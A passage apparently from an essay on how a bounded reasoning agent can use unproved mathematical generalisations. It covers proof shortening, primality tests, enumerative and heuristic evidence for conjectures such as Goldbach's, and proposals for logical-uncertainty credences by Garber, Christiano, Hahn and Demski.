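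All these results compare the shortest proofs that exist, but a bounded agent has to find its proofs. An extra axiom never makes the shortest proof longer, but it gives the agent more options to search through. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving* (2015) tested this on random theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It added other random theorems as axioms and compared the proofs that two automatic provers found with and without them. The extra axioms led to shorter proofs relatively rarely, and to longer ones considerably more often. This shows that an agent can't expect to gain from new axioms unless it has some idea of when to use them. It doesn't show that a well-chosen generalisation would hinder an agent, because the added axioms were random and already derivable.

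### The Paris-Harrington principle

In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a natural statement about finite sets that is true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic. It strengthens Ramsey's theorem, whose simplest case is that among any six people there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. In general, we choose numbers k, m and n, and colour each n-element subset of {0, ..., N−1} with one of k colours. A set is homogeneous if all its n-element subsets have the same colour. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a homogeneous set with at least m elements if N is large enough.

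Paris and Harrington also require the homogeneous set to be "large", meaning it has at least as many elements as its smallest member. The set {3, 5, 8} is large and {4, 5, 6} is not. Their principle is that for all k, m and n there is an N for which every colouring has a large homogeneous set with at least m elements.

For any particular k, m and n, Peano arithmetic proves that a suitable N exists, because an agent can try one N after another and check all the colourings. Each instance is an existence claim, unlike an instance about prg, so the principle is a Π2 sentence. With n colours and m = n + 1, the smallest suitable N grows so fast that it eventually overtakes every computable function of n that Peano arithmetic can prove to have a value for every input. An agent therefore usually cannot prove an instance by trying values of N.

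Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, asks how much induction an agent needs to prove the instances in a reasonable length. Theories weaker than Peano arithmetic restrict induction to simpler properties, which logicians rank by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. IΣ_j is the theory that allows induction up to level j. For colourings of n-element sets, Freund reports that IΣ_(n−1) has natural and comparatively short proofs. He proves that in IΣ_(n−2) the proofs of certain instances are "ridiculously long" once n is sufficiently large. These instances state that there is a large homogeneous set of at least n+1 elements, and their number of colours depends on n in an elementary way. Under the usual numbering of proofs, none of their proofs has a number below F(n−3), where F outgrows every function that Peano arithmetic can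 prove has a value for every input. In IΣ_(n−3), instances with only eight colours already have such long proofs, with F(n−4) as the bound.

A simpler result in the same paper, for a fixed level of induction, shows why the proofs are so long. Peano arithmetic can prove that every existence claim provable at that level is true. Freund uses this to extract a function g that turns any proof of an instance into a bound on N, and Peano arithmetic proves that g always has a value. If the proofs were short, g would give a moderate bound on N. But the smallest N grows faster than any function that Peano arithmetic can prove always has a value, so the proofs must be enormously long.

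Freund argues that these long proofs cannot follow any natural idea. If one intelligible idea produced a proof for every n, we should be able to show by elementary means that it worked, but elementary means cannot justify a procedure whose outputs grow so fast. He concedes that "sufficiently large" may be so large that his result has no practical significance.

The Paris-Harrington principle would greatly help an agent that has only a fragment of induction, since it reduces each of these instances to a single substitution. An agent with all of Peano arithmetic would gain less on individual instances. It already has the extra level of induction, and a primitive recursive procedure (one whose loops all have bounds fixed in advance) writes out the comparatively short proofs. This agent would mainly gain new general theorems, such as the consistency statement of Peano arithmetic, which follows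 from the principle together with Peano arithmetic.

### Kreisel's conjecture

Suppose that, for some property A and some fixed number k, for every n Peano arithmetic proves A(n) in at most k lines, however long each line is. The logician Georg Kreisel conjectured that Peano arithmetic then also proves the generalisation "for every x, A(x)".

Formal arithmetic writes the number n as 0 preceded by n copies of the successor symbol, which means "the next number after". Cavagnetto explains that a short proof about a very large n cannot use all the information in this expression, so the same reasoning should work for other numbers. For example, a ten-line proof about one million probably doesn't depend on the number being exactly one million. The converse of the conjecture is trivial, because an agent that has proved the generalisation can derive each instance in a constant number of extra lines,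 as Buss notes in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*.

Pudlak credits Matthias Baaz with an example of what Kreisel's conjecture would mean for an agent that adopts an underivable generalisation as an axiom. The agent can then prove every instance in the same small number of lines. If the conjecture is true, no fixed number of lines would be enough to prove all the instances without the axiom, because otherwise the generalisation would be derivable. Every underivable generalisation with derivable instances, such as the one about prg, would therefore save an unlimited number of lines on its own instances.

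Cavagnetto describes the conjecture as an open problem for Peano arithmetic. Buss explains that Parikh proved it in 1973 for a version of Peano arithmetic in which addition and multiplication are relations instead of functions, so the agent has to write "z is the sum of x and y" and cannot build compound expressions such as (x + y) × z. Tohru Miyatake proved the conjecture in 1980 for fragments of arithmetic with finitely many axioms. Pudlak's proof for these fragments gives a stronger result. For each property and each k, there is a threshold such that if the fragment proves the property in k lines for a single number above the threshold, then it proves the property for every number from that one on.

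Whether the conjecture holds also depends on how we write the axioms. Buss describes an artificial axiomatisation of arithmetic in which every theorem has a proof with the same small number of lines. Each axiom joins a theorem A to a trivial equation whose length encodes an ordinary proof of A. A machine can recognise these axioms, and the agent can prove A from one of them by discarding the equation. All the instances of an underivable generalisation then have short proofs, so the conjecture is false for this axiomatisation. Parikh and others exclude such cases by requiring the axioms and rules to follow a finite number of patterns.

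### Miller's primality test

A generalisation can also save computation without helping the agent prove anything. Suppose an agent wants to know whether an odd number is prime. If the number has 1,000 binary digits, trying every divisor up to its square root takes around 2^500 divisions. Gary Miller published a much faster test in 1976, but his proof that it always gives the right answer assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about where a certain family of functions can equal zero.

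The test writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It picks a base a, computes the remainder when a^d is divided by n, and squares this remainder s − 1 times, taking the remainder on division by n after each squaring. This gives a list of s remainders. The number n passes for base a if the first remainder is 1 or if n − 1 appears anywhere in the list. Every prime passes for every base smaller than itself. If n is prime, squaring the last remainder once more always gives 1, and only 1 and n − 1 leave remainder 1 when squared. A number that fails must therefore be composite, even though the test finds no factor.

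For example, 560 is 2^4 × 35. With base 2, the remainders for n = 561 are 263, 166, 67 and 1. The first is not 1 and 560 does not appear, so 561 is composite (it is 3 × 11 × 17). But a composite number can pass for some bases. For instance, 2,047, which is 23 × 89, passes for base 2 and fails for base 3.

To be sure that n is prime, the agent needs to know how many bases to try. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that the generalised Riemann hypothesis implies that every odd composite n fails for some base no greater than 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. So the agent tries every base up to that limit, reports "composite" as soon as n fails, and reports "prime" if n passes every time. A number with 1,000 binary digits requires at most about 961,000 bases. With fast multiplication, the running time is roughly (log n)^4.

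In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena announced a primality test that runs in polynomial time and needs no unproved assumption. The published version took about (log n)^10.5 steps, and Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later reduced this to about (log n)^6. For a number with 1,000 binary digits, the improved version still takes a million times as many steps as Miller's test, ignoring constants and smaller factors. So a polynomial-time test does not require the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but an agent that trusts the hypothesis can use Miller's much faster test.

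The agent can also test whether a number is prime without relying on the hypothesis, by choosing bases at random. Michael Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible bases. If the agent chooses 20 bases at random, a composite number will pass for all of them with probability below one in a trillion. Trusting the generalised Riemann hypothesis is therefore most useful to an agent that cannot choose at random or will not accept even this small risk. But that agent still risks error, because Miller's test might classify some composite number as prime if the hypothesis is false. Nobody knows whether the hypothesis can be derived from the axioms that mathematicians use, so for now an agent can only believe it without proof.

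### What requires the generalisation itself

To accept the verdict "prime" for a particular n, the agent only needs to believe that if n is composite, some base up to 2(ln n)² will show it. It doesn't need to believe the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The claim about n is one instance of a Π1 generalisation, and the agent can be confident of it without having an opinion about numbers it will never test. It can't quickly verify the instance first, because it would have to find out by another method whether n is prime. So to save computation, the agent has to believe something without proof, but only the instances it uses. Similarly, a high credence that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction shorter than a billion symbols is enough for most purposes, without a belief that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

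An agent that wants shorter proofs needs an extra axiom, though sometimes one instance of a generalisation is enough. If a proof uses the consistency statement only for proofs of up to a billion symbols, the agent can adopt that instance, which is less risky than adopting the whole statement. But even if the agent adopted every instance of a generalisation, there would be a computable limit to how much its proofs could shorten. A proof with k symbols can mention only the finitely many instances that fit into k symbols, and each of these has a proof from the original axioms. A program can therefore find those proofs and calculate how long the k-symbol proof would become if they replaced the extra axioms. By Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, an underivable generalisation shortens some proofs by more than any such limit allows.

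The tower of 2s shows why the generalisation can do more. The agent can apply the consistency statement to a number it has only described, and so prove that there is no contradiction shorter than the tower. To use the corresponding instance as an axiom instead, it would have to write out the number, which for n = 6 already has more binary digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Each instance of the generalisation is already a theorem, so any new theorem the agent gains must depend on the generalisation itself. For example, an agent could trust Miller's test on each number as it came up and still be unable to prove that a program using the test will be right about every number someone might enter.

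## What can count as evidence for a mathematical generalisation without a proof?

An agent that relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, even for a single number, needs some reason to think it true, and nobody has proved it. Mathematicians have other reasons for trusting conjectures like this one, and few people deny that these reasons help them choose what to try to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* notes that challenging the primacy of proof requires the stronger claim that such reasons can justify believing the conjecture.

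### Checking instances

The obvious thing to do with Goldbach's conjecture is to try it on one even number after another. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reported in 2014 that it holds for every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10^18, and *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still gives this as the record. That makes about two billion billion instances without an exception. Philosophers call the step from instances to a generalisation enumerative induction. (The induction axioms of Peano arithmetic are something else, since an agent uses them in deduction.)

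Three other conjectures also passed every check for a long time, and all three are false.

Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, describes a conjecture that George Pólya made in 1919. Pólya was counting the prime factors of numbers, with repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He checked the numbers up to 1,500 and found that, at every point, at least half of the numbers so far had an odd number of prime factors. He conjectured that this always holds. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere below e^832, a number with 362 digits. Two years later R. Sherman Lehman found a specific failure at 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the first one is at 906,150,257.

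Mertens's conjecture, from 1897, is about a similar count. Among the numbers from 1 to x that no square larger than 1 divides, M(x) is how many have an even number of prime factors minus how many have an odd number. The conjecture is that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x when x is greater than 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a counterexample, and nobody has found one since. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed M(x) for every x up to 10^16. From x = 33 to 10^16, its size never exceeds 0.571√x. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that the first counterexample lies below about e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with more than eight billion billion digits. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) calls trying to find its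 exact location futile at present.

The last case concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss approximated it by the logarithmic integral li(x), which is the area under the curve 1/ln t from 0 to x. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes, and li gives about 78,628. According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), Gauss found li(x) too large at every x up to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it always is. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often, but his proof gave no idea where. In 1933 Stanley Skewes assumed the Riemann hypothesis and obtained the first upper bound on the first sign change, 10^(10^(10^34)). The bound has since come down to 1.398 × 10^316, but nobody knows a specific x at which π(x) is larger than li(x).

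Littlewood's theorem also explains why checking was so uninformative. The usual lead of li(x) over π(x) is of the order of √x/ln x, and he showed that the difference li(x) − π(x) reaches, in both directions, at least a constant times √x/ln x multiplied by ln ln ln x. Roughly, π(x) can get ahead only when ln ln ln x is big enough. Extending Gauss's tables a thousandfold would hardly have changed this quantity, which is about 1.0 when x is three million and about 1.9 when x is 1.4 × 10^316.

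### Baker's argument that small numbers are a biased sample

In 2007 Baker argued from cases like these that checked instances give no support to a generalisation about every number, and so should not increase anyone's confidence in it. He drew on the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that positions in the number series, unlike positions in space, are not interchangeable. Baker called a number "minute" if we can write it in decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents of exponents. Every instance that anybody will ever check concerns a minute number, and infinitely many numbers are not minute. Size also affects a number's properties. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, but 10^10 has twenty. So, he argued, our samples are always biased, and they make up a vanishingly small part of the whole.

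Sean Walsh and Dan Waxman replied that scientific samples are biased in much the same way. All the ravens we have seen lived fairly near us in space and time, yet we still generalise from them. Baker answers that we have no prior reason to think distance from us affects ravens, whereas we know that size affects numbers. This seems fair, though he placed his boundary badly. He gave the claim about li(x) as his one example of a claim that might hold for all minute numbers and fail later, but it first fails below 1.398 × 10^316, which is still among the minute numbers. Mertens's conjecture also first fails at a minute number, although no computer could get there by counting.

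Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, uses credences to address the problem. The numbers are divided into blocks, and an agent has credence 0.7 in a generalisation about them. The agent thinks that finding no exception in the first block would raise this only to 0.701, because the numbers in it are all small. Its credence that the first block has no exception must then be 0.7/0.701, or about 0.9986. Its credence in the generalisation is the product of its credences that each block has no exception, given that the earlier blocks have none. If 250 blocks each had a credence no higher than the first block's, the product would already be below 0.7. So at most 248 other blocks can be more doubtful than the first, and the agent must regard the infinitely many remaining blocks as at least as safe.

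This rules out the view that larger instances are always better evidence, at least for an agent whose credence in the generalisation is above 0. But it doesn't make small instances reassuring, because the blocks can be of any size. One of the 248 could run from 10^18 to 10^400 and contain most of the risk of a counterexample, and Gauss's conjecture did turn out to fail in that range. Paseau concludes that a sceptic can still object that small numbers are unrepresentative, provided the objection isn't that small numbers are special.

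Baker still thinks the sample is biased, but he now thinks the bias helps. If 1,000 professional athletes all stay within a supposed limit on human endurance, that is better evidence for the limit than if 1,000 random people do, because athletes are the most likely to exceed it. Similarly, the numbers up to 1,000 are unusually rich in special cases. The only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144, and Goldbach's conjecture has to make an exception for 2, the only even prime. A conjecture that holds for these numbers has therefore passed a severe test. Baker adds that mathematicians nearly always start with small numbers and work up, which would be odd if they thought small numbers were poor evidence. But this habit is weak support for his view, because small numbers are also the easiest to calculate with.

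Baker limits his claim to conjectures that don't become riskier as numbers grow. One that does is the claim that no number is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. We should expect it to fail somewhere, because larger numbers have more cubes below them, and it first fails at 87,539,319. The three conjectures above suggest a further limit. Checking small numbers is a severe test of a conjecture that would fail if a single number had a peculiar combination of properties. But each of these three is about a running total and fails only when many slow fluctuations happen to line up, so small numbers test it very mildly.

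Goldbach's conjecture makes a claim about each even number greater than 2, and larger numbers seem less likely to be exceptions. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, reports that the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to rise, though with fluctuations. Every even number checked from 100,000 up can be written in at least 500 ways. An exception beyond the numbers checked would require a sudden drop to zero.

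### Treating the primes as random

A heuristic argument can estimate how unlikely such a drop is. In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér suggested modelling the primes as a random set that includes each whole number n from 3 on independently with probability 1/ln n. The probability comes from the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime.

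An even number n can be split into two parts in about n/2 ways. In Cramér's model both parts are prime with probability at least 1/(ln n)², so the expected number of splits into two primes is at least about n/(2(ln n)²). The chance of having none is about e^(−n/(2(ln n)²)) or less. For n = 1,000 the expected number is about 10.5 and the chance of having none is about 1 in 36,000. For n = 10,000 the expected number is about 59 and the chance is below 1 in 10^25.

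The sum of these chances is the expected number of exceptions. It is about 0.002 for all even numbers above 1,000, so somebody who had checked only the first thousand numbers and trusted the model would already expect no exceptions. People have now checked the small numbers, where almost all of the risk lay, and the sum for the even numbers above 4 × 10^18 is smaller than 1 in 10^(10^14).

Taken literally, though, the same model gives a false result for odd numbers. The calculation never used the fact that n is even, so it also yields about 2,600 ways to write 1,000,001 as a sum of two primes. There are none, because one of the primes would have to be 2, and 999,999 is divisible by 3. The primes are not independent, since all but one of them are odd. If we ignore 2, let only odd numbers be prime and double their probability, we get no ways for 1,000,001 and about 5,200 for 1,000,000, where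 the true figure is 5,402. G. H. Hardy and Littlewood worked out similar corrections for 3, 5, 7 and so on. A proof of their formula for sums of two primes would imply Goldbach's conjecture for all sufficiently large even numbers.

Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that Cramér's model also fails in a less obvious way. In the model, the stretch of numbers from x to x + (ln x)³ contains about (ln x)² primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. At x = 10^100, that is about 53,000 primes among 12 million numbers. Maier showed that for the real primes, no matter how large x gets, some stretches have too many primes by at least a fixed percentage and others have too few by at least a fixed percentage. His proof uses stretches that start near multiples of an enormous product of small primes. The numbers with small factors occupy the same positions in all of these stretches, and the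 proportion of numbers left over differs from the average among all numbers.

A fixed percentage error in the model's estimates would not matter for Goldbach's conjecture. For the largest even numbers checked, the model predicts around 10^15 ways to write each as a sum of two primes, so it would have to be wrong about almost all of them for the conjecture to fail. When a conjecture has only a small margin, the same error could reverse the prediction.

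The computed instances supported Mertens's conjecture, but a heuristic argument counted against it. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1 for each number that counts towards M(x). About 61% of numbers count, so the typical size of the total is about 0.78√x, and the total is certain to pass √x infinitely often. I. J. Good and Robert Churchhouse made this comparison in 1968, when every computed value agreed with the conjecture. The coin model correctly predicted that the conjecture fails, but it predicted the failure too early, because a sum of coin tosses would almost certainly have passed √x long before 10^16.

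### The presumption of independence

These arguments all start by treating two things as independent unless there is a reason not to. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether this principle can be given exact rules, as proof has been. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form. Their *heuristic estimator* would be a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns an estimate. Unlike a proof, such an argument can lose its force when another is added to the list.

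They propose Boolean circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, as a simple setting for studying such estimators. Suppose two gates each output 1 on half of all inputs, and both feed into an "and" gate. With no other information, the estimate is that the "and" gate outputs 1 on a quarter of the inputs. If someone then points out that the second gate always gives the opposite output to the first, the estimate falls to 0. Neither estimate requires running the circuit on any input, as sampling would.

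Christiano and colleagues set out coherence conditions that an estimator should meet. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find reasonable without also accepting spurious ones. This is a practical difficulty for an agent, because somebody who wants the estimate to be high can supply only the arguments that raise it, even if each argument is sound. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it returns a quarter but expects further arguments to raise the estimate to a half on average, it should already have returned a half.

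The 2024 paper also discusses a "no-coincidence principle", roughly that any mathematical fact that looks like a wild coincidence has a heuristic argument that explains it. In 2025, Eric Neyman turned a version of this into an exact conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the claim that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs. If a circuit behaves randomly, each has a 2^(−n) chance of being an exception, so we expect 2^n exceptions, or 1,024 when n is 10. Neyman conjectured that there is a fast program that accepts any circuit for which the claim is true, if given the right short piece of advice, but that for 99% of random circuits no advice makes it accept. The advice doesn't have to be a proof. If the conjecture is right, a surprising generalisation about a circuit always has a reason that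 an agent with limited time could check.

### Fruitful consequences

A conjecture can also gain support from its consequences. Pólya described the pattern in which A implies B, B turns out to be true, and A therefore becomes more credible. Deducing A from B would be a fallacy, but the increase in credence follows from the laws of probability. If A implies B, an agent that learns B should change its credence in A from P(A) to P(A)/P(B), so B supports A more strongly the more the agent had doubted B. For example, if P(A) is 0.3, learning B raises the credence in A to only 0.33 if P(B) was 0.9, but to 0.75 if P(B) was 0.4.

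Goldbach's conjecture implies that every odd number from 7 on is a sum of three primes, because we can subtract 3 and apply the conjecture to the even number that remains. Ivan Vinogradov proved this for all sufficiently large odd numbers in the 1930s, and Harald Helfgott proved the full statement in 2013. Paseau counts results like this as evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, along with a proof that the proportion of even numbers that are exceptions tends to zero. By the formula above, these results can't add much support, since number theorists were already nearly sure of them for heuristic reasons.

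A conjecture's consequences can also be evidence against it. Before Haselgrove's disproof, number theorists knew that Pólya's conjecture implies certain exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Baker explains that they thought these relations unlikely and so doubted the conjecture, even though every computed instance still supported it.

Gödel applied the same reasoning to axioms. In 1947 he suggested that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and clarify a whole field so much, that we would have to accept it as we accept a well-established physical theory. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had already said much the same of their axiom of reducibility, which they admitted was not self-evident. An axiom's consequences count as evidence for it only if we accept them on other grounds, as we do 1 + 2 = 3. Otherwise any axiom would support itself,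 since it is one of its own consequences.

### Random tests for primality

Rabin's random version of Miller's primality test gives evidence with a proven error rate. A composite number passes k rounds with probability below 1/4^k, as *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) notes. In 1976 Rabin reported that 2^400 − 593, a 121-digit number, had passed with 100 random bases. A composite number would pass that many rounds with probability below 1 in 10^60. Other mathematicians later proved that the number is prime.

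This bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes. The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are. Among odd numbers with 1,000 binary digits, only about one in 347 is prime. If an agent picks one of these numbers at random and it passes 20 rounds, the risk that it is composite is at most about 346 times 1/4^20, or about 3 in 10 billion. Two more rounds reduce this bound by a factor of 16.

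"n is prime" is a small generalisation, since it implies that n passes for every base. Checking 20 bases is very convincing, while checking 1,500 numbers gave Pólya little evidence, for two reasons. First, there are finitely many bases, so the agent can pick one at random with equal probability, which is impossible with all the natural numbers. Second, by Rabin's theorem, if n fails for any base, it fails for at least three quarters of them, whereas Goldbach's conjecture would be false even if it had only one exception.

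### Does such evidence give knowledge?

Most mathematicians would say that Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true, but that nobody knows it is. Don Fallis has argued since the 1990s that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to insist on proof. They accept proofs that have gaps, are very long or rely on computers, all of which may contain errors, but reject a random test whose chance of error they can make as small as they like. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a 1998 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis was inclined to think that results supported by such tests should appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

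Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, defends the mathematicians who reject probabilistic proofs. A reader can check an ordinary proof without trusting its author, but a list of 20 bases for which a number passes the test is good evidence only if the author chose them at random, and the reader has to take that on trust. The author might have tried a hundred bases and reported only those that worked. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that random arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition. The reader can run the test again with her own bases. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that the community's goals matter but denies that the goal of transferability explains a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. Whoever is right, Easwaran's objection has little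 force for an agent that runs the test itself and knows how it chose the bases.

Another objection compares the test with a lottery. Before the draw, someone who holds one of a million tickets has excellent evidence that it will lose, but most philosophers deny that she *knows* it will. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, argues that if a random test can give us knowledge that a number is prime, the odds can give her knowledge that her ticket will lose. Paseau thinks the two cases differ because the ticket holder would have had the same evidence if her ticket had been the winner, whereas a composite number would almost certainly have failed the test.

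Paseau also argues that philosophers' leading accounts of knowledge don't rule out knowing a mathematical statement without a proof. Some, such as the account of knowledge as true belief from a reliable process, cover non-deductive evidence in mathematics as readily as proof. Others, such as the account on which a fact must cause the belief in it, were never meant for mathematics. None of them accepts proof but excludes all other evidence. This leaves his opponents to justify requiring proof, but it doesn't settle the matter, since they may have found a condition that the general accounts overlooked. One possible condition concerns whether a mistaken belief would have an explanation. If a published proof is mistaken, it contains a faulty step, but if Goldbach's conjecture fails somewhere far beyond 4 × 10^18, there may be no explanation of why it held until then.

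An agent that has to choose a credence can do so before this dispute is settled. The credence should reflect the strength of the evidence, and someone who denies that the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture gives knowledge can still agree that it is strong.

### When the generalisation is underivable

Checked instances of a Π1 sentence are equally good evidence when the agent's axioms cannot prove the generalisation, because each true instance is derivable whether or not the generalisation is. The usual example is the consistency of standard set theory. Set theorists have worked with the axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, and by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove that there is none. Paseau finds that philosophers disagree about how strongly this record supports consistency. Waxman calls the justification "fairly weak", while John Burgess thinks consistency is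 a reasonable assumption, partly because people have used the axioms in daring ways. The worry about size also applies here, since every proof that anyone has written down is short. Paseau doubts that length matters for proofs in the way that size matters for numbers. But someone who distrusts one axiom should give little weight to proofs that don't use it.

Heuristic arguments are also about truth, so they are no weaker when the statement cannot be proved. They work best when the randomness is real. For example, a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program that outputs it. Heuristic arguments are much less useful for judging whether a set of axioms is consistent. The number of proofs grows exponentially with their length, so if each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a contradiction, a contradiction would be certain. An agent that believes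 the axioms are consistent needs a reason not to treat the proofs as independent, such as that the axioms are all true of some structure.

Using a generalisation's fruitful consequences as evidence takes more care. If Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove the generalisation, no calculation will ever contradict its negation, just as none contradicts the false axiom that prg has a bad output. The agent can still learn from predictions that follow quickly from the generalisation if it seriously doubted them before calculating.

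Random sampling with a proven error rate cannot provide evidence for a generalisation that has no proof. It requires a finite range of cases, and any true generalisation over a finite range can be derived by checking each case. An agent can therefore use this kind of sampling only on individual instances of the generalisation.

For Π2 sentences such as Goodstein's theorem, direct calculation often cannot confirm even the early instances. An agent with only the Peano axioms can prove some of these instances by cleverer arguments, but its best reason to believe the whole theorem is that set theory proves it. To rely on that proof, the agent needs evidence for the axioms of set theory.

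## Can an agent get sensible credences by updating only on what it proves?

A Bayesian agent revises its credences by conditioning. When it learns a statement E, its new credence in any statement A is its old credence in "A and E" divided by its old credence in E. The simplest way to extend this to mathematics is to treat proofs as evidence. The agent starts with a credence in every sentence of its language, searches for proofs, and conditions on each theorem it proves. For example, if it gives credence 0.8 to a sentence T and 0.4 to "A and T", then after it proves T, its credence in A becomes 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

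Updating only on proved theorems can work only if the agent starts out incoherent, since a coherent agent already has credence 1 in every theorem. But the agent must still obey some laws of probability, because conditioning on a theorem T makes no sense if, say, its credence in "A and T" is higher than its credence in T.

### Good, Hacking and Garber

Good's revised axiom, which covers only the equivalences an agent has seen, drops very little from the original. But it doesn't determine what probability two statements should share once the agent sees that they are equivalent. If the agent had credence 0.3 in one statement and 0.7 in the other, it could move both to 0.3, 0.7, or another value.

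In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking relaxed the requirements on agents further. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* explains that he counted a statement as possible for an agent unless the agent knows it is false. The agent's credence in A may then exceed its credence in B unless it knows that "A and not-B" is false. Hacking did not even require an agent that knows both A and "if A then B" to rule out not-B, because he thought such requirements would soon demand omniscience again.

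A bookmaker can win money from an agent by calculating a digit of pi that the agent hasn't calculated. Hacking's answer was to judge the agent only by its bets against a bookmaker who knows no more than it does. Eells objected that an agent then counts as rational whenever it hasn't noticed its own incoherence, however obvious that incoherence is.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal comes closest to conditioning on theorems. It addresses a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory, but a Bayesian who is already certain of the drift can't raise any credence by conditioning on it. On Garber's account, the physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory entails the drift.

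Garber gives the agent a small language suited to the problem it is working on, and adds sentences of the form "A entails B". The agent treats these sentences as having no internal structure, so it can assign them any credence and condition on them after finding the derivations. Garber keeps all the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". Eells objected that under those laws the agent must still have credence 1 in very complicated tautologies. A truth table for a sentence with 100 basic parts has 2^100 rows. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, and that giving them a smaller language does not represent this limitation.

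Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the laws until the agent finds a proof is also incomplete, because the agent still needs some credence in the meantime, perhaps in an implication that it suspects but hasn't proved.

### Coherence within a finite memory

In the abstract of his 2014 report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, Paul Christiano suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. He thinks the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn correctly from evidence. He also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what we observe, so observations can be evidence about mathematics. For instance, an agent that sees a calculator display 391 after someone enters 17 × 23 gets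 evidence that 17 × 23 = 391 without proving it.

Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes a way to relax consistency that came out of a December 2013 workshop with Christiano and others. The agent keeps only a limited set S of sentences in memory. Its credence in A must equal its credence in "A and B" plus its credence in "A and not-B", provided S contains all three. It must give two equivalent sentences the same credence only if S contains every sentence in a proof of their equivalence. So an agent that is certain of the Peano axioms is also certain of their simple consequences, but it may doubt any theorem whose proof needs sentences outside S.

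Many different sets of credences meet these conditions, so the workshop's participants looked for further requirements. A program should be able to compute the credences and quickly estimate the effect of a new axiom. As S grows, the credences should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences enter S. A sentence of length *l* should have a credence of at least 2^(−*l*) unless coherence forces it to 0. And if the agent learns that 90% of a list of statements are true, its credence in each one should be about 0.9 unless it has a logical reason to treat that one differently. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent credences that maximise something like entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread), with more weight on short sentences. Hahn considered none of the workshop's ideas finished.

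### Demski's random theories

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) gets credences from a random process. A simple grammar generates sentences by choosing each symbol with a fixed probability, so a given short sentence usually comes up more often than a given long one. The process draws sentences one at a time, forever, and keeps each one unless doing so would make the set of kept sentences inconsistent. The credence in a sentence A is the probability that A is eventually kept.

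Suppose the process can draw only A, not-A, B and not-B, each with probability 1/4, and that A implies B. If A comes up first, it gets in. If not-A or not-B comes up first, A is excluded because it would contradict either one. If B comes up first, A and not-A are equally likely to come next, so A gets in half the time. The credence in A is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the same reasoning gives 5/8 for B. A's credence is no higher than B's, as coherence requires.

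Demski proves that credences formed this way are always coherent. A provable sentence can't contradict anything consistent, so the process keeps it when it eventually comes up. If the process has kept A, and A implies B, it can never keep anything that contradicts B, so it eventually keeps B too. To reason about numbers, the agent can start the process with the Peano axioms already in place. A generalisation that those axioms neither prove nor disprove, such as the one about prg, then has a credence strictly between 0 and 1, because either the generalisation or its negation could come up next.

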